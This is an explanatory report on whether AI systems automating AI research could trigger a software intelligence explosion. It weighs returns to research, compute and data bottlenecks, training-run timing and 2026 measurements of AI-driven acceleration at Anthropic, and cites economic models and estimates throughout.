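New tools and factories take time to build, but a better program can run on chips that already exist. An AI that does AI research could therefore improve itself without waiting for new hardware, and each improvement might help it find the next one. But improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

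### The loop on fixed hardware

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that AI can do every part of AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. They define software as everything besides hardware that makes an AI system better, including its network design, its training methods and data, and the tools around it. Better software can let the same chips run more copies of an AI, run each copy faster or run a more capable AI. To measure all three on one scale, Eth and Davidson say software has doubled when the AI's research output rises by as much as it would with twice as many copies.

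Many copies of the AI could run from the start, because running a trained model takes far less computing than training it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens per task. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per task gives a workforce equal to 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would take no more computing to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

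To show how the loop can fade or accelerate, they imagine AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the hardware can run only one researcher, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, two researchers need three months for the 6 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If the three doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over one month. Each takes three quarters as long as the last, and if that pattern continues, the total never exceeds eight months however many doublings there are.

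### When progress accelerates

The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In symbols, if *S* is the level of software and *R* is cumulative research,

S = R^r

To double *S*, *R* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled, because it grows in step with the software. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

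2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, this factor is less than 1, so the doublings get shorter and their total length is finite. If the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, the formula for a geometric series gives a total time of *T*/(1 − *q*). The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | Time for all later doublings to finish |
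|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 4.5 years | Never |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 months | Never |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 0.79 times | 4.4 months | 4.8 months |

Software can still improve quickly for a while when *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.7, the starting pace is so fast that software would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months before the slowdown became obvious.

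With *r* at 1.5, the formula predicts infinite progress in under five months, which is impossible. One reason is that *r* must fall as software approaches its physical limits. Another is that each round of improvement takes time. By the sixteenth doubling, the AI would have less than a day to design its successor, test it and put it to work. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord found that progress can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. This makes such an explosion harder to achieve than the economic models suggest. Progress could still grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

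### Estimates of r

No fully automated research workforce exists to study, so Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from the history of human research. They compare how fast software improved in a field with how fast its number of researchers grew. In image recognition, the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate of *r* from those data is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common kind of optimisation problem), 1.6 for reducing the data a program needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

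Eth and Davidson first raise their guess to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and the new abilities that better training brings. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the data come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing, which may explain some of the progress in software. The final range is a judgement, and it includes values above and below 1.

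Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did a similar analysis in 2025 for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues use, run from 1.2 to 1.9. Only one of the three 90% intervals, from 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1, and the widest reaches down to 0.4. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Depending on how they defined the field, this count could miss contributors from neighbouring fields or include people who did not contribute. The estimates also describe the efficiency of training a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of running one.

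Chan and colleagues think growing computing power biases these estimates upwards, since some algorithms work well only at large scale. But the estimates leave out later stages of training, which biases them downwards. They may also undervalue talent, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

Using averages from Ho and Whitfill, Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly fully automated research would accelerate if nothing else slowed it. They started from the current pace, at which better software doubles training efficiency about every four and a half months, and found that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now.

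This result depends heavily on how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up research, although *r* determines whether the loop accelerates at all. The averages imply that doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, which is hard to believe because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, a tenfold acceleration would take 23 months with the same *r* of about 1.4. If it raised the pace by only 23%, the middle value in a later model by Davidson, the same acceleration would take about six years.

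### Capability and efficiency

Measuring software progress with a single number hides the difference between having more AI researchers and having better ones, which may decide whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

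Tadepalli, who works at the AI policy institute GovAI, divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can do. By these definitions, an AI that writes better code with the same amount of computing has become more efficient, though most people would call it more capable.

Acceleration can sustain itself only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve quickly. Suppose AI can do 90% of the research with infinite efficiency, but extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. Humans still have to do the remaining 10%, so research goes at most ten times faster until AI can do some of that too. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

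Each condition has its own version of *r*. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at AI companies about 2.4-fold. Comparing the two on a logarithmic scale gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability by the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the task lengths in a standard test set, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do until then. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

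He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the share depends on the ranges he chose for noisy data, some of which cover different periods.

The rate of efficiency growth accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained older network designs with and without later innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the scale of training. If only that part could continue on fixed hardware, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and the self-improvement loop would quickly fade. This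 is probably too pessimistic, since today's hardware is already large enough to benefit from new algorithms that need scale. Still, the answer depends heavily on what happens to software progress when the hardware stops growing.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use. It also assumes that AI never does every research task, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely efficient. These simplifications bias the result in different directions.

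### How much AI contributed in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. By August it was also doing 26% of the company's research and development work largely unaided. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2025, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that the company's best model multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

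The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the figures). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, because there had been none. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of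 the acceleration, which would mean AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

People still directed the work. Anthropic's researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, and Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

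The estimate has several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The benchmarks consist of easily checked tasks, on which AI may improve faster than on others, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

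The result also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7 without the newest of them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that this pattern no longer fits when the unreleased models are included. He adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

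METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but had little confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July.

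### Why the measurements disagree

Employees told METR that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR treated the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence because it came from informal polls on the company's chat system. Both figures could still be roughly right. In Davidson's later model, doubling the number of researchers speeds up software progress by 23%. At that rate, twelve times as many researchers would make progress only about 2.1 times as fast, because they would duplicate work and share the same computers.

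Counting code is even less reliable. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considered what eight times as much code implies. If engineers spent half their time coding and the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double their output, including their output of code. They could produce eight times as much only if they had previously spent at least seven eighths of their time coding. More likely, now that coding takes less effort, people write programs they would not have bothered with before, and those programs are less valuable.

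Controlled comparisons also have problems. METR (2026) measured how long experienced programmers took on tasks with and without AI. For newly recruited developers, the estimated time saving was only 4%, and the margin of error included zero. But the gains might have been much larger for the developers and tasks that dropped out of the trial, so METR is redesigning the experiment. The most helpful experiment would compare the same AI researchers with and without AI, but it is hard to organise, according to The Decoder.

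Self-reports probably overstate AI's contribution, while trials that lose the keenest users probably understate it. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic is the most relevant to the self-improvement loop because it is based on the models the research produces, but METR has to guess how much of the change AI caused.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks AI research will speed up but not accelerate out of control. In a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. He grants that AI is already superhuman in some fields where machines can generate unlimited practice and check every answer, such as games and formal mathematics, but he doubts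 that AI research is like those fields.

Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time were about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. On METR's benchmark, a leading model could complete tasks of about three hours at the same success rate. Extrapolating from another index gave four hours for one OpenAI model and 11 for the next, which is 16 to 44 times the length OpenAI saw in practice. Naam also cites a graph from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none fully autonomously.

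These figures show that AI was far from replacing researchers in mid-2026, but they are a poor measure of the loop's strength. An AI that fails at long tasks can still speed up the people who use it, and METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came this way. The success rates are also hard to interpret. If models fail one 15-minute task in seven, length is probably not the only obstacle, and they may often lack background knowledge a colleague would have. Researchers may also give AI harder problems as it improves, which would keep the success rate flat even as the AI got better. Naam acknowledges that his comparison with benchmarks is not like for like.

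How many tasks count as fully autonomous depends on how strictly autonomy is defined. No task met the strictest standard in the graph that Naam cites, but Anthropic put the share of work done with only high-level supervision at 26% by August. OpenAI's data also stop in July, whereas METR's figures include stronger models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

Naam is probably right that the loop was not sustaining itself in 2026. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, but the company was still using human researchers and adding computing power, and a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without growth in either. A loop five times too weak might take many years to become strong enough, or only a few if the share of research AI can do keeps growing at its recent rate. So his estimate is better evidence about the present than about what happens when AI can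 do nearly all of the work.

### How quick and how big

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to predict what would follow full automation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulated progress on fixed hardware, with a wide range of values for three main quantities: the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and *r*.

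To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagined a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. In their model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of about 15. Both factors are far below 30 because the researchers still share a fixed amount of computing for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers gave similar or larger numbers. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8, and acknowledged that weaker AI systems might already have found the easiest improvements by then.

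For *r*, they started with the 1.4 from image recognition. They doubled it because better training also produces more capable AI, then raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They reduced it to 3, and then to 1.7, because experiments would have to run on fixed hardware. Finally, they reduced it to 1.2 to allow for the improvements that researchers will have used up by 2030. They let the true value be up to three times higher or lower. The adjustments are large guesses, and together they bring the estimate back close to 1.4.

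In the simulations, software alone had about a 60% chance of delivering more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of delivering more than ten. It had about a 40% chance of delivering three years' worth within four months. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden say that readers should trust these estimates to at most one significant figure. They think that fitting 30 years of progress into one would require a radically new kind of AI.

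Most of the speed in the middle case comes from the initial jump. With *r* at 1.2 and the middle value for the returns to parallel work, each doubling would take about 97% as long as the last. Progress would therefore barely accelerate after the jump, and it would slow down once *r* fell below 1. The more explosive outcomes need a higher *r* that stays high over many doublings, and software that still has a great deal of room to improve.

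### How much better than a brain could software be?

Davidson and Houlden estimated the room for improvement in AI software by comparing AI training with human learning. If a person's brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does roughly 10²⁴ FLOP of computing in 30 years. They guessed that training the first AI able to automate its own research would take 10²⁸ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. Software could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at between 100-fold and a million-fold.

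They then asked how far human learning is from the best possible. The largest item on their list is experience. Language models learn most efficiently from roughly 20 words or word pieces for every adjustable number in the network. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but, by their count, takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, a model could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training. Because the rule may not apply, they estimated the gain at between tenfold and 100,000-fold.

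The other items were smaller. Most of what people experience has nothing to do with their work, and teachers could present the useful part much better. Brains must keep their wiring short, and each synapse can change only in response to nearby activity, whereas a computer can adjust a whole network at once. AI systems could also share what they know without putting it into words. Multiplying all the guesses gives a gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10¹⁰ because some items might overlap. Combined with the gap between AI and human learning, this range leaves room for software to improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶.

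They acknowledge that this is the weakest part of their model. They know of no example of a gain much larger than the one Epoch AI found, in which the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years. Counting one piece of data a second is also arbitrary, because a second of sight and sound contains far more information than a single word. And counting only a lifetime's computing leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. A machine that started from nothing would have to make up for some of that, so human learning may be less efficient, and the gap between AI and humans smaller, than the comparison suggests.

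The starting point may also be wrong. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the first AI to automate its own research needed no more than that, its training compute would already be within a hundredfold of a human's lifetime of learning, at the low end of their range. On the other hand, Naam observes that the best models still need far more training data than people do, which suggests they have a lot of room to improve.

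Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, cited by Davidson and Houlden, expect much less. They argued in 2025 that a software-only explosion was unlikely to improve algorithms more than about tenfold. On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models, a tenfold gain in efficiency equals about eight months of recent progress, a gain of 10⁶ about four years, and 10¹⁶ about eleven. Either of the larger gains would probably take an AI that already matched the best human researchers well beyond them, while a tenfold gain might make it only somewhat better, however quickly it arrived.

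## Could computing, data or training time hold software progress back?

Better software needs no new factories, but finding it takes computing power. Researchers usually can't tell in advance whether a new training method will work, so they train two models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. If the change helps a small model, they try it in a larger one, and sometimes only a full-sized training run shows whether it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs.

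A company that automated its research would gain millions of AI researchers but no extra chips for their experiments, and running the researchers would also take chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

### A ceiling on the pace

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a firm that keeps its costs down will use σ% more of it relative to the other. For AI research, the standard formula is

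pace of progress = (a × E^p + (1 − a) × L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *E* is the computing available for experiments, *L* is labour, meaning research work by people or AI, and *a* is the weight of computing. Today's amounts count as 1, so today's pace is 1 as well. (If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^a × L^(1−a).)

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and σ is 0.5, so that *p* is −1. The pace is then 1/(½ × 1/E + ½ × 1/L). If labour (*L*) grows without limit while *E* stays at 1, the second term shrinks towards zero and the pace levels off at 2. With σ at about 0.83, *p* is −0.2 and the ceiling is (½)^(−5), or 32. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

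| Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

The ceilings also depend on the weights. If computing had a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at 0.83 would be about 8.

A ceiling on research speed eventually ends an explosion, because each doubling of software takes more research than the last. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research doubles software 1.4 times, the middle estimate for image recognition, and research can reach at most 32 times its original speed. Software progress falls back to its original pace once cumulative research has grown 32-fold, and by then software has improved by a factor of 32^1.4, or 128. Software has recently improved about sixfold a year, so the whole gain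 equals a little under three years of progress at that pace.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy imply that software progress could speed up by a maximum of between about 2 and 100 times. One estimate for American factories, an elasticity of 0.7, gives a maximum of 5 times. Software would then improve less than tenfold before progress fell back to its original pace.

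### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing per employee rose for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing. They used staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period.

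The first model counts all research computing alike and estimates an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of 2.58. Labour could then easily replace computing, which would put no ceiling on progress. The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so it divides research computing by training compute, and its estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is within the margin of error of zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

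The models give different results because some use the price of raw computing and others use the price of a full-sized experiment. Raw computing became cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could easily replace staff. But training runs grew faster than computing became cheaper, so the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is becoming more expensive probably can't do without it.

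Both results are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no data series on research computing, so they assumed, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption distorts the results only if the true ratio changed. It is a bigger problem for the second model because it holds constant the number of full-sized experiments, which is the quantity that model is about. The first model is sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing. One alternative calculation gave 0.89, just below the threshold, which implies a ceiling of about 300 if the weights are equal.

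Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first model. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing were all that mattered.

By September 2026 the evidence had hardly improved. Cunningham and colleagues list this study as the only estimate and call it inconclusive. They add that nobody knows whether the need for experiment computing grows with the size of training runs, which is where the two models differ. AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour, so a better estimate would need their internal figures.

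Cunningham and colleagues made only a rough estimate of the loop's current strength. They calculate that progress could sustain itself on fixed hardware only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That is a gain of about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. The gain per point seems to be rising as models improve, but it would fall again once labour became plentiful if the elasticity is below 1.

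### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually measure the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automation could multiply AI research labour many thousands of times. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

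Davidson also finds the lower ceilings implausible. A ceiling below 10 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up today's AI progress tenfold. He thinks they could, by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping failures early and optimising every part of the software. He puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour would still speed up progress tenfold, so a shortage of computing would be a serious limit only in the later stages.

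Experiments also need less computing as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this gain cancels out because better methods also raise the ability of the largest models, and researchers have to keep up with those models. Davidson replies that researchers could extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that for ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-full-sized experiments has fallen, yet progress has not slowed.

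This reply fails if small experiments are poor guides to large runs. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI). Other methods show their value only in large runs. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with training compute, and training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time. In the experiments that compared the Transformer with the LSTM, most of the total efficiency gain came from two such scale-dependent changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data.

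Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this idea with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further does nothing until *T* grows too, so an AI with fixed hardware could not keep improving through better algorithms alone.

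The history of AI may exaggerate how much software progress depends on more computing. Developers had more computing every year, so they looked for methods that made good use of it and had little reason to look for others. A company whose hardware stopped growing might find methods that suited smaller runs, as university laboratories already try to do. However, Epoch AI points out that the organisations with the most computing, such as OpenAI and Google, made many of the most notable discoveries. This could be because discovery needs large experiments, but those companies also employed many of the best researchers.

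Automated researchers would each have very little computing. A gigawatt of Nvidia's B200 chips can do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If a million AI researchers shared it equally, each would get 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, about a 500,000th of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They could pool their shares for large tests, but then most of their ideas would wait or go untested.

Davidson has since accepted that methods which depend on scale could "very plausibly" block a software explosion. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he reasons that if software would have improved only half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimated returns to research must also be halved. An estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and the self-improvement loop would fade.

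In 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year on fixed hardware. This is close to the estimate of about 15% for a similar event in the Epoch AI essay, which leans towards strong computing bottlenecks.

### Running out of things to learn from

Language models learn most of what they know from human writing, and Davidson thinks the limited supply of good text has already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs. But he doesn't expect the quantity of text to hold back the software loop. Better software needs less computing and data to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

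AI can also produce training data. A small model can learn from a larger one's output with little computing. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took only 3% as much computing to train. But training a model that is better than any before it requires data containing something that no existing model or person does reliably, so copying a stronger model isn't enough.

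Fields where answers can be checked easily and reliably can supply such data. If a model solves one in a hundred problems of a certain difficulty, 100,000 attempts will produce about 1,000 correct solutions, which a proof checker or software tests can pick out. The next model trains on those solutions and solves more. Because no human has to know the answers, human ability doesn't limit this process. Mathematics and programming can therefore overcome the data limit sooner than management or law, where nobody can check a million decisions overnight.

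AI research falls between these extremes. A program can measure in minutes whether a change makes training faster, but it can't check whether a new design will work in a run a thousand times larger without using a lot of computing power. Even a perfect check wouldn't guarantee steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour held up much better, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about how far such agents could get.

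Sceptics doubt that AI could learn all of AI research from data it produces itself. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the news site Transformer, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that the work includes skills people learn only through experience, such as judging which experiments are promising or running a huge computing cluster. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Recording it could take months or years, and Reed expects the first attempts to fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says that a shortage of experts limits how fast it can work and that rushing would produce poor results.

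Davidson expects two further problems once AI overtakes human researchers. It would have no better experts to copy, so it would have to produce better examples itself. Today's models also learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs, and no such material would exist at first for the AI's own inventions. So AI might match people at using methods that people invented but understand its own new ones less well.

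Davidson argues that data problems would slow the explosion without stopping its acceleration, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 weeks. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they last 12, 9 and about 7 weeks, and each is still a quarter shorter than the last. But the conclusion depends on that multiplier staying constant. If it grew by more than a third with each step, as it might if every new method moved the AI further from anything humans had written about, the steps would get longer instead. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

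An AI that had mastered AI research would still have to learn other work. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely in the near term to accelerate only in narrow, easily checked tasks than across the board. Davidson thinks AI would learn other work quickly, because a good learning method transfers between fields even when the skills don't. AlphaZero used the same method to master chess and Go, and the Transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. Davidson calculates that if AI learned as efficiently as people, a thousand workers in one occupation could provide about 300 years of experience by wearing cameras for four months. But chess and Go have exact rules, so success at them is weak evidence that a method would work for jobs without such rules. Companies may also refuse to share their records.

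### Waiting for a training run

Even with enough data and computing, training a large model from scratch takes months, according to Forethought's first report on the software loop. If a run takes three months, only four generations of models can be trained in a year, however quickly the AI comes up with new ideas.

Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, by giving it better tools, making it cheaper to run or training it further. Much of the recent progress in Anthropic's Claude models came from further training.

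A company can also shorten its runs. To have the best possible model on a given date, it can start early with older methods and train for a long time, or wait for better methods and train briefly. If software improves by a factor of e^g a year, a run of *t* years on fixed chips gains computing in proportion to *t*, but its software is out of date by a factor of e^(gt). The company should therefore maximise

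ln t − g × t

which gives a best length of t = 1/g. At the recent pace of about sixfold a year, *g* is 1.8 and the best length is nearly seven months. If the computing available also grows 4.5-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the best length is between three and four months. If software progress on fixed hardware became ten times as fast, it would be 20 days, and if a hundred times as fast, two days.

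Cutting a training run from nearly seven months to 20 days on the same chips leaves a tenth of the computing, but at the faster pace of progress, better software would make up for that in about seven weeks. By this calculation, training time delays the acceleration by weeks or months and doesn't prevent it. But the calculation assumes that good methods work equally well with any amount of computing. If the best methods need large runs, shorter runs would lose part of those methods' benefit.

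### An experiment that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing for experiments, and measure how much progress each team made. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the computing, or both.

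The survey would be cheap but could hardly settle the matter, because managers could not guess precisely enough to tell the possible elasticities apart. With equal weights, the formula predicts that doubling labour alone makes progress 1.33 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.40 times if it is 0.83, 1.41 times if it is 1 and 1.46 times if it is 2. With a hundred times the labour, the predictions are about 2, 6, 10 and 30 times as fast, which are far enough apart to distinguish easily. A company could not hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but it could give some teams a hundred times as much AI labour.

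The trial would have to last long enough for teams to reorganise their work around the extra help. The company would also have to try the resulting methods in a full-sized training run, because a method that works better in small tests may lose its advantage at scale. Only a few companies have the chips to do this. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss why AI companies hold the decisive data and the case for making it public.

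## How fast could an AI get better and more hardware?

If a shortage of computing power slows an AI's research, the AI could design better chips, help people build more of them, or find a new way to make them. The added computing power would let it think faster or run more copies, which would speed up its work, including its work on hardware. An old argument holds that this loop alone could produce unlimited growth within a few years.

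### Ever-shorter doublings

Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are AI systems running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

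2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would grow without limit by then.

The idea goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, although his equations count researchers and ignore how fast they think:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

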